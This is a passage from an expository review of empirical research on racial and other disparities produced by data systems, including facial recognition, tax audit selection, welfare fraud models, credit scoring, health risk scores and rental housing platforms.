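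In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) combined local governments' contracts for facial recognition with news-based records of protests, and found that local unrest led officials to buy more of the technology. A simple comparison of places with and without the cameras could therefore make them look useless, or even harmful to order.

To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, since people protest more often on days that suit being outdoors. They found that good protest weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition. Because the weather is close to random, this is better evidence than a comparison of protest totals. But cities don't buy cameras at random, and those that do buy them may also hire officers or train them better. News reports are also an imperfect measure of protests in a country with censorship. A government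 that controls the streets more tightly may also control the news more tightly, so fewer protests may be reported even if just as many take place.

The American studies by Alsan and Yang, Penney, and Marthews and Tucker measured what people gave up out of fear. The two Chinese studies concern other kinds of harm, and Xu's measured what officials did to people they had identified.

### Hiding criminal records from employers

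The model of statistical discrimination predicts that employers who can't see applicants' records will rely more on group averages. Researchers can test this with laws that hide records from employers. Many US states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, named after the box that applicants tick on a form if they have a criminal conviction. The laws aim to help people with records, and because Black men are more likely to have one, supporters also hoped to narrow the racial gap in hiring. Most of the laws only delay the question, and employers can still run a check later.

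For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after local laws barred application forms from asking about criminal records. They randomly gave each applicant a typically Black or typically white name, and either a felony conviction or none. Where forms asked about convictions, applicants without one received 63% more callbacks, so the question hurt people with records.

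Before the law, employers that had to remove the question gave white applicants 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. Afterwards, they gave them 43% more. Employers that had never asked the question served as a comparison, since a general change in the job market would have affected them too. This is the strongest design among these natural experiments because the researchers randomly assigned the names employers saw, and only the date of the law was outside their control.

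Agan and Starr think employers replaced the missing answer with an exaggerated estimate of how often Black men have convictions. That is worse than the textbook model, in which employers know the true average. Their experiment measured only callbacks, so it can't show who got the job or whether rejected applicants found work at another firm.

Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, used the Current Population Survey, a monthly US household survey, to compare actual employment from 2004 to 2014 in places that had adopted "ban the box" laws and places that had not yet done so. The laws reduced employment among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%.

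Later work has made this result much less certain. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in the dates and coverage of the laws. The estimate from the Current Population Survey hardly changed, but they could no longer detect any effect on employment in the American Community Survey, which is much larger and should make an effect of that size easier to detect. They could not fully explain the difference. Robert Kaestner and Xufei Wang, in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, also found no consistent effect on the employment of less educated men of any racial group.

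The evidence is also mixed on whether the laws achieve their main aim. Terry-Ann Craigie (2020) found that they raised public-sector employment among people with convictions by about 30%, and found no evidence that they disadvantaged young Black men. Evan Rose (2021) followed people with criminal records after Seattle passed a law covering private employers and found hardly any effect on their jobs or earnings. Employers there could still check records before hiring, so the law may only have delayed rejections.

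The experiment and the employment studies can both be right, because many employers never asked about convictions and a man who misses one interview may find a job elsewhere. There is therefore good evidence that employers rely more on race when they can't see a criminal record, but only weak evidence that Black men have missed out on many jobs as a result.

### Banning credit checks

Some US states have restricted employers' use of credit reports. Supporters argued that people who had lost a job and fallen behind on their bills could not get work because of those unpaid bills. Black Americans have lower credit scores on average, so one might expect these restrictions to help them.

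Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson (2016), in *Deleting a Signal*, found the opposite. They compared states before and after a ban, and jobs that a ban covered with jobs it exempted. The bans reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by about 7% to 15%. Black workers hired under a ban were also 3 percentage points more likely to leave or lose the job, which suggests that employers had become worse at choosing among Black applicants. The results for white and Hispanic workers were less clear.

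Their explanation depends on what else an employer can go by, not on which group has better scores. If a white employer learns less from interviews and references about Black applicants than about white ones, a credit report adds more to what the employer knows about the Black applicants. Removing the report therefore increases employers' reliance on the group average most for Black applicants. A record that looks unfair on average can thus protect individuals whose own records are good, which is the most specific form of the defenders' argument.

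Only about ten states had passed such bans, many of them during or soon after the recession that began in late 2007, when employment among Black workers fell especially sharply. Comparing covered with exempt jobs helps separate a ban's effects from the recession's, but exempt jobs, such as those in finance, differ from covered jobs in other ways. The causal evidence is therefore weaker than in Agan and Starr's experiment, where the applications differed only in details the researchers assigned at random.

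Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, studied the same kind of law with different data. Employment rose by 2.3% to 3.3% in neighbourhoods with low average credit scores, so the bans helped some of the people they were meant to help. But Black workers did relatively worse. One possible reason is that, after a ban, job advertisements more often asked for a college degree or more years of experience, which can exclude people regardless of their credit.

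## Outcomes of government scoring and identification systems

The natural experiments measured how people or employers responded when a data system changed, but most did not measure how a system selects some people over others. To study that, researchers need a copy of the system or the records of its decisions, and governments seldom release either. Even with good access, researchers may not know the race of the people in the records, what investigators would have found about people they never investigated, or whom caseworkers would have chosen without the system.

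### Tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits about one in 190 individual returns, mostly by letter. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates from 148 million returns for 2014 that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people:

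odds of being Black = national odds × L(first name) × L(surname) × L(area)

Each L is the frequency of the name or area among Black people divided by its frequency among everyone else. In an invented example, 12% of the population is Black, so the odds that a person is Black start at 12 to 88. The person's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the area four times as common. Together these multiply the odds by 24, giving a 77% probability that the person is Black. The formula assumes that names and areas are unrelated within each racial group. This is not quite true, but estimates from the area alone gave similar results.

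Elzayn and colleagues then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. If b is a taxpayer's probability of being Black, and Y is 1 for an audited return and 0 for any other, the estimates are:

low estimate = Σ bY / Σ b − Σ (1 − b)Y / Σ (1 − b)

high estimate = Cov(b, Y) / Var(b)

The first estimate counts a taxpayer with b = 0.77 as 77% of a Black taxpayer and 23% of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups, so the estimated gap is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same names and neighbourhoods. The second fits a straight line to audit rates as b rises from 0 to 1. It is too high if people with typically Black names and addresses face more audits for some other reason, such as low income. Both conditions held among 2.5 million taxpayers whose race the Treasury found in North Carolina's voter records, so the true gap probably lies between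 the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. On the low estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others.

Most of the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. The IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap. About 70% comes from the difference in audit rates between Black and non-Black claimants, although other ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. Audits of the credit also fall heavily on the very poor. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) calculates that without the projects that check eligibility for the credit, the peak audit rate among people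 with almost no income would have been about 0.7% instead of 1.2%.

Software selects most of these audits, and it does not use race. To find out why it still picked more Black claimants, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know what audits would have found on returns that the IRS had not considered suspicious. They used nearly 72,000 audits that the IRS had carried out on randomly chosen returns for research. Among the credit claimants in this sample, they simulated several selection rules, each of which audited 1.45% of claimants, the real rate:

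| Rule for choosing audits | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total of unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total of unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS's main audit programme for these claimants targets overclaimed credits, and a simulated rule with the same target nearly reproduces the real gap. A rule that targeted all unpaid tax, including the part due to overclaimed credits, would reverse it. Black claimants more often claim a child who does not qualify (27% against 16%). One likely reason is that the rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child. The claimants who owe the most hide business income, and few of them are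 Black. Barocas and Selbst described this problem of choosing a target, and here its consequences have been measured.

Looking for all unpaid tax would make each audit more expensive, so the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants on a fixed budget. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other claimants. But in the simulation, audits selected for all unpaid tax yielded $10,164 each. That is about $4,200 more than audits selected for overclaimed credits, which far exceeds the extra cost per audit.

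The choice of target explains only part of the gap. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits, the gap between Black and other claimants would be 1.1 percentage points, but it is almost 2. Prediction errors may explain part of the rest, and some of these errors come from linked records. The IRS compares claims with birth certificates, which more often lack the father's details when the child is claimed by a Black taxpayer.

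Werfel (2023), then head of the IRS, wrote to Congress that internal work had confirmed the general findings. The IRS promised to cut postal audits of such credits substantially, and it had already changed how its risk scores use information about where children live. According to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the IRS used to take a fixed number of cases from some groups of returns, although late filers differ from early filers. It now picks the most productive cases as the season goes on.

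### Welfare fraud models in Europe

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Some had to send in documents, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes. Outsiders obtained the model but not the results of the investigations. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) explains how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model.

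The model used 315 facts about each person, including caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It passed them through 500 decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions. The journalists made copies of the city's training data, gave everyone in each copy the same trait or set of traits, and ran the model again. It flagged about 2.2 times as many people when everyone had poor Dutch as when everyone had good Dutch, and 25% more when everyone was a woman than when everyone was a man. When everyone was a migrant mother, it flagged more than five times as many as when everyone was a single Dutch man. Nothing else differed between the copies, so these traits must have raised people's chances of being flagged. But some of the invented people, such as pensioners with toddlers, would hardly ever exist in real life.

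In Rotterdam's own tests, the model was only 50% better than picking people at random. In a random sample, 21% of recipients had broken a rule. If the improvement applies to that figure, about 32 of every 100 people flagged would have broken a rule and 68 would not.

The city withheld the results of past investigations, so the journalists could not tell whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often or whether the model wrongly flagged them. Even these results would have been weak evidence, because the city had chosen many of the cases from anonymous tips or in campaigns aimed at particular groups. Age affected the score more than anything else, but only 52 people in the training data were under 27. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 and later agreed that the language questions were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

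Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model after the national childcare-benefits scandal and a court ruling against SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud. Its software, Smart Check, used 15 facts about each welfare application to decide which ones an investigator should examine. None of the 15 was nationality or gender. The city ran the journalists' tests on real outcomes and gave them the totals, which Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses. The results for the first version depend on what one means by unfair:

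| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

A non-Dutch applicant with a sound application was much more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. But among flagged applicants, the Dutch were more likely to have nothing wrong with their applications. The figures imply that the city had labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones as worth investigating, which is why both can be true. When these rates differ, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot be equal on all four measures. The labels depended on caseworkers' judgement, so the difference in rates may partly reflect their prejudice.

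The city decided to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear the same share of wrongful investigations. In the first version, this share was almost twice as high for people with non-Western nationalities as for those with Western ones. To correct this, the city gave more weight in training to past applications from Western nationals that were worth investigating and to sound ones from non-Western nationals. In tests, the gap almost disappeared.

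From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the earlier bias, and wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations with a higher success rate, but the number of investigations rose and the success rate barely changed. In November the city announced it was abandoning the project. A stricter threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but it is less clear why the bias reversed.

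Amsterdam also had a record of what caseworkers did without the model, which most studies lack. Caseworkers too wrongly investigated women more often than men, but they appeared to treat non-Dutch applicants slightly better than Dutch ones. The first version of the model was therefore more biased against non-Dutch applicants than the caseworkers it was meant to replace. During the pilot, however, the model did all the screening, so nobody knows whom caseworkers would have picked from the same applications.

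Evidence from Sweden comes closer to measuring wrongful suspicion, because the social insurance agency had investigated some parents at random as well as those its software chose. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed 2017 data on claims by parents who had stayed home with a sick child. They found that the software wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree more often than others. These findings may not apply to later versions of the software.

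In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions tested its model for checking requests for advance benefit payments. The results, which became public in 2024, showed that referrals differed by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for differences by race. It argued there was no immediate concern about discrimination because a member of staff makes the final decision. France's benefits agency CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

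### Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

In 2013 the Chicago police drew up a list of 426 residents whom a formula rated as most likely to be involved in gun violence, as victims or offenders. The formula relied on arrest records, particularly on whether someone had been arrested with a person who was later killed, or with an associate of such a person. The list was partly meant to protect people, since the police could visit those on it, warn them and offer help.

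The RAND researchers Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated this first version in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). They compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but the police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. The researchers also examined the trend in homicides across the city and found no effect.

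Officers had received little guidance on what to do with the names. Saunders and colleagues suspected that some officers turned to the list for suspects after a shooting, which would explain the extra arrests. The people on the list did not become victims more often. This is evidence against another explanation, that the formula picked up a danger the comparison missed, because people in more danger should also become victims more often.

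The police later used other formulas to score several hundred thousand people, so these results may not hold for those versions. In 2020, after the police had dropped the programme, the city's inspector general criticised its use of arrests that had not led to a conviction. When a score counts such arrests, police attention can itself raise a person's rating, which is the same feedback loop as in the patrol models, but applied to individuals.

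### Why a small error rate produces many false matches

British police make around 25,000 searches a month for unknown people's faces among about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each photo a similarity score and lists those above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software using photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police photos, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

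With the threshold at 0.8, the software listed at least one wrong person in 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the database. If f is the chance of a false match between two photos, and all comparisons are independent, a search of N photos gives:

expected number of false matches = N × f

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^N

A 2.7% chance of at least one false match among 180,000 photos means that f is about one in 6.6 million. An officer comparing just two photos would almost never get a false match at that rate. But a search of 19 million photos would produce 2.9 false matches on average, and the chance of at least one would be 94%. The results for other thresholds are:

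| Threshold | True matches found in the test | Searches with a false match, 180,000 photos | Projected false matches per search, 19 million photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 15 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 2.9 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2 |

These projections illustrate the effect of database size, but they are not estimates of police errors. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey cite police documents in which only 56% of real searches produced any possible match, right or wrong, before a brief change of threshold in 2024. Real images are often of lower quality than the test photos, which can lower the scores of both right and wrong matches. Some algorithms also do not treat a search as a series of independent comparisons.

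### Face-recognition errors by group

False match rates varied widely by ethnicity and sex. At a threshold of 0.8, false matches occurred in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for white women. At a threshold of 0.9, the test produced no false matches, but the software missed 13% of true matches for Black people, 9% for white people and 2% for Asian people.

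A false match puts at risk someone whose photo is already in the database, usually of the same sex and ethnic group as the person the police are looking for. The laboratory calculated who would be the top false match if the people searched for had the same ethnic and gender mix as the people arrested. Black women make up about 1% of those arrests, but they were 9% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.7 and 4% with no threshold. Part of the excess at 0.7 comes from the test database, in which a sixth of the photos showed Black women.

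Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. These figures combine right and wrong matches, so they do not show how many real suspects the police would have missed.

The authorities will not say which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office reports that the software finds more than 99% of true matches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, the range in which the large differences between groups appeared. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told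 it about the bias despite regular contact.

The Home Office relies on human checks. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both review each match. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match. Another Home Office *Summary* (2025) finds that the replacement software can be highly accurate, with no significant differences between groups. The Home Office planned to test it in police work in early 2026.

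The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition software that companies submit. NIST (2019) found that, when comparing two photos, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. But in database searches, the algorithms with the most equal results were also among the most accurate, so a police force does not have to give up accuracy to get more equal results.

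NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the page for its current tests, explains that false match rates can differ between groups even when the photos are good, for instance because the software was trained on too few faces from one group. Missed matches depend more on the photo, such as whether there was enough light on dark skin. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that with surveillance images, accuracy is much lower and differences between groups seem to be larger.

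*Facial Recognition Systems in Policing and Racial Disparities in Arrests* (Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared arrest rates in more than a thousand US cities. Where the police used face recognition, arrest rates were higher for Black people and lower for white people than in other cities, so the racial gap was wider. The paper suggests that biased software, officers' excessive trust in it and officers' own prejudices may all contribute.

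The comparison can't show that face recognition caused the wider gap, because police forces that buy it may already differ from others in how they patrol and whom they stop. Probably only a small share of arrests begin with a face search, so a large effect on a whole city's arrest rates would also be surprising. Researchers would need police records of which arrests began with a face match and how those cases ended to test the link directly.

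## Outcomes of credit, health and rental-housing systems

Mortgage lenders record who applied, who got a loan and who repaid it, and US law makes them report applicants' race. Researchers lack this kind of data for police face searches. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), which tests language models as loan underwriters, gives the 2023 refusal rates for conventional home-purchase loans: 16.6% for Black applicants, 12.0% for Hispanic white, 9.0% for Asian and 5.8% for non-Hispanic white applicants. Loan officers' prejudice, lenders' software and the contents of credit files could each cause part of this gap.

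### Prices and refusals at online and face-to-face lenders

A lender may charge one borrower more than another because the loan is riskier, so researchers who compare interest rates need a way to rule out that explanation. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, did this by studying loans that lenders sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two government-sponsored companies bear the loss if a borrower defaults, in return for a fee that depends only on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers are in the same fee bands for both measures, the lender cannot be charging one of them more to cover a higher risk of default.

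Within the same cell, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more interest than other borrowers on home-purchase loans and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $200,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is $158 a year. At FinTech lenders, which take applications online and rely mainly on software, the gaps were 5.3 basis points on purchase loans and 2.0 on refinancing. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that lenders charge more where they have few competitors or where customers seldom compare offers. Software can identify customers who seldom compare offers as well as a loan officer can.

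This 2019 draft reports that FinTech lenders discriminate about 40% less, but the peer-reviewed version, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), does not support that finding for the same type of loan. In the 2022 version, FinTech lenders' price gaps were similar to those of other lenders, and smaller only for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. The estimated yearly cost to minority borrowers was "over $450 million" rather than $765 million.

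The draft also reported that face-to-face lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants about 6% more often than similar white applicants, while FinTech lenders showed no such gap. Bartlett and colleagues called this result preliminary because they lacked some of the information that lenders use. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential records that included applicants' credit scores, debts and incomes, as well as the recommendations of the government-backed underwriting software, which does not use race.

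In 2018 and 2019, lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Among applicants with the same recorded risk and the same software recommendation, lenders refused Black applicants about 2 percentage points more often than white applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often. A study of Boston in 1990 found a gap of about 8 points after similar adjustments. The 2-point gap may still overstate unequal treatment, because the most lenient lenders had almost no unexplained gap, which suggests stricter lenders were reacting to risks missing from the records, such as low savings.

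Bhutta and colleagues attribute the improvement since 1990 to better compliance with fair-lending law, and think automated underwriting may have helped. They found no clear evidence that the unexplained gap was smaller at FinTech lenders. It is therefore plausible that automation corrects loan officers' bias, but the case is weaker than the 2019 draft implied. Bhutta and colleagues also measured only unequal treatment of applicants with equal files, and most of the gap in refusals comes from differences between the files.

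### Thin files and noisy scores

A credit score can be right on average for a group and still predict poorly for individuals in it. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested this by linking the anonymised credit files of 50 million people to property records and to marketing data on race and income. Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid a mortgage, so they checked whether refused applicants later fell behind on other debts, such as car loans.

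A widely used credit score was less accurate for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others, with an area under the curve (AUC) 7% to 9% lower. The AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

Blattner and Nelson then tried to close the gap by training a separate model for each group, giving minority borrowers more weight in training, and using machine learning on hundreds of features, but none of this helped much. The contents of the credit files, such as few loans, a short history or past defaults, explained about half of the difference in accuracy. This problem arises in data collection, so changing the scoring step cannot fully fix it.

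A second estimate, from a model of lenders' decisions, put the typical error in minority applicants' scores at 2.2 times that of other applicants. In the formula for statistical discrimination, r = V / (V + E), V is the variance in true creditworthiness and E is the error variance, which is 2.2², or 4.84, times as large for minority applicants. If V is the same in both groups and r is 0.8 for non-minority applicants, r is only 0.45 for minority applicants, so a good score helps them much less.

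In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, making credit scores equally precise for both groups removed up to half of the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the additional approvals went to people whom lenders should have accepted on economic grounds. The estimate holds everything else in the market constant, so it measures the effect of noise in the scores rather than of any particular reform. The results also suggest a feedback loop, in which people who can't borrow don't build the credit history that would help them borrow later.

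These results are consistent with the evidence on loan officers. Software that ignores race can remove the part of the gap that comes from an officer's prejudice, but it can't make up for missing payment histories.

### Who gains from machine learning

A better statistical model can even widen the gap between two groups while increasing approvals in both. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 5%. An older model puts the risk at 6% for everyone in a pool of 100 white and 100 Black applicants, so the lender refuses them all. A more flexible model divides the pool into people with a 3% risk and people with a 9% risk. If 60 of the white and 40 of the Black applicants have the lower risk, the lender now approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The average estimated risk falls to 5.4% for white applicants and rises to 6.6% for Black applicants.

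*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. It found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from a switch to machine learning. According to a summary by FinRegLab, a research organisation, the switch would probably increase approvals in all groups but could raise average prices for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

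Machine learning might do this by inferring applicants' race from other data, which the researchers call triangulation. They found that the models' greater flexibility in using legitimate predictors mattered more than triangulation, so deleting proxies for race would not remove most of the effect. The results on approvals and prices come from a simulated market, not from lenders that had switched models.

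### Scores that underestimate Black borrowers' risk

Two recent studies found that scores understated the risk of lending to Black people, whereas critics often assume that a biased score must exaggerate it. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans that an online platform made in 2019 without human involvement. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

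The platform had aimed for higher returns from Black borrowers and men, so the lower returns it got from them were not deliberate. Coots and colleagues could not see the platform's risk score, so they built a model from the same data. It underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors, but lending law forbids this, and doing so would make Black borrowers pay more on average. The test covers only people who got a loan, so it can't show whether the platform refused the right applicants.

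Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. In 2020 the average credit score was 719 for white, 670 for Hispanic and 621 for Black people. The direction of the bias in these scores depends on how bias is defined, as in Amsterdam's welfare model. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black and 47% of white people fell seriously behind on a payment in the next four years, which suggests the scores favoured Black people. But the scores disadvantaged Black people when compared with white people who had the same later payment record, because Black people had started with lower scores.

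An earlier study by VantageScore, the company that produces the score, found no racial bias of the first kind. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result, then showed that it arose mainly because the company had guessed people's race from their zip codes. They had to link more personal data to detect the error.

Blattner and Nelson, who studied mortgage applicants, did not find that scores underestimated minority applicants' risk. Bakker and colleagues studied the whole population, including many people who never apply for a mortgage. They also found that about 91% of people had a credit file by age 30, with little difference by race, but by that age 73% of Black people and 36% of white people had a recent serious delinquency on file, most often an unpaid phone or utility bill. Income and wealth explained at most about a third of such gaps.

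### A health score that predicted cost instead of illness

Hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nurses and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined one such score at a large US teaching hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year, without using race. The hospital automatically considered the top 3% for the programme.

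The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, but the error was using cost as a measure of need. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the programme's cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

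To measure this effect, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated what would happen if sicker Black patients below the cut-off replaced healthier white patients above it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. This calculation used patients' actual illnesses, which a score would have to predict. When the researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic illness.

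The software's maker found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tested a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%. This is strong evidence that a company can correct such an error without asking for patients' race or abandoning the score. Doctors could override the original score but undid only a small part of the bias, which is evidence against relying on human review. The study measured who would qualify for help, not whether patients' health improved.

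### Where online listings appear

Home-seekers can only choose from the homes they hear about. *Housing Search in the Age of Big Data* (Boeing, Besbris and colleagues, 2020) uses 1.4 million rental listings from 2014 on Craigslist, a free US classified-advertising site, to compare each neighbourhood's share of listings with its share of vacant rental homes. More than half of majority-white neighbourhoods had more listings than their share of vacant homes would predict, compared with fewer than a quarter of majority-Black or Latino ones.

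In 1.7 million Craigslist rental listings from 2017 and 2018, those for homes in Black, Latino and poorer neighbourhoods contained less information. They gave more space to grounds for rejecting tenants, such as past evictions, and less to describing the home. The racial difference persisted among neighbourhoods with low poverty. Craigslist passed this inequality on but did not create it, since landlords wrote the listings and chose where to post them.

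The neighbourhoods missing from Craigslist were not all missing from the internet. Hess, Walter and colleagues (2022), in *Segmented Information, Segregated Outcomes*, collected about 2.45 million listings in the 50 largest US metropolitan areas. They compared three general sites with GoSection8, a site for families with housing vouchers. For each neighbourhood they calculated:

representation = (actual listings + 1) / (expected listings + 1)

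The expected number of listings in a neighbourhood depends on its share of recently rented homes. If a neighbourhood has 1% of these homes and a site carries 1,000 listings in the area, the expected number is 10. If the neighbourhood has 21 listings, its representation is (21 + 1)/(10 + 1), or 2.

Homes of the same size cost at least 20% more on the general sites than on GoSection8. But GoSection8's listings clustered in fewer neighbourhoods, which were poorer, had more Black residents and already housed many voucher holders. The clustering was stronger in more segregated metropolitan areas. GoSection8 placed all paid listings before the free ones, and the paid listings had roughly 30% higher odds of being in a high-poverty neighbourhood. In the researchers' model, this tilt towards poor areas appears only where the dissimilarity index between Black and white residents exceeds about 0.47.

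Hess and colleagues had no data on users, so they can't say whether GoSection8 changed where anyone moved. Many landlords in better-off areas refuse vouchers, so a family without the site might search longer and end up in the same neighbourhood, or lose its voucher when the time limit expires.

### Errors in tenant-screening reports

Rental applicants may have to pass a background check. Tenant-screening companies search credit files, eviction cases and criminal records, and sell landlords a report, often with a score. The best evidence on accuracy concerns the records behind these reports. In *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (2021), Adam Porton, Ashley Gromis and Matthew Desmond examined 3.6 million court records from 12 states. On average, 22% were unclear about how the case had ended or misrepresented the tenant's eviction history, so a tenant who won in court may appear to have lost.

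Linking records adds further errors. In *The Problem with Criminal Records* (2024), Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart compared the official state records of 101 people in New Jersey with two kinds of private background check. Between 50% and 60% of participants had at least one entry on a private check that did not match their official record, and about 90% had an official entry that the check missed. The participants all had criminal records, so these rates do not apply to tenants in general.

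Neither study measured how often a wrong entry led a landlord to refuse someone. Accurate entries can also exclude people unfairly. Tenants in the SafeRent lawsuit objected to how heavily a screening score weighted credit history.

### Rent-setting software and race

Some large landlords set rents with software, from companies such as RealPage, that recommends a price for each flat using data on rents and vacancies, including competitors' data. In the strongest study of its effect on rents, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim recorded which buildings adopted such software between 2005 and 2019. They estimated that rents would be about 4% higher in a market where every landlord used the software than in one where none did, but they did not examine race.

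*Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade, 2026) covers 583 neighbourhoods in ten metropolitan areas. It has no data on which landlords used RealPage's pricing software. Instead, it measures the share of rental homes that five large property companies owned in 2019. Ranade chose these companies on the grounds that the Justice Department's 2024 complaint named them as participants in RealPage's pricing scheme. But RealPage was the only defendant in that complaint, and when the department added six landlords in January 2025, none of the five was among them.

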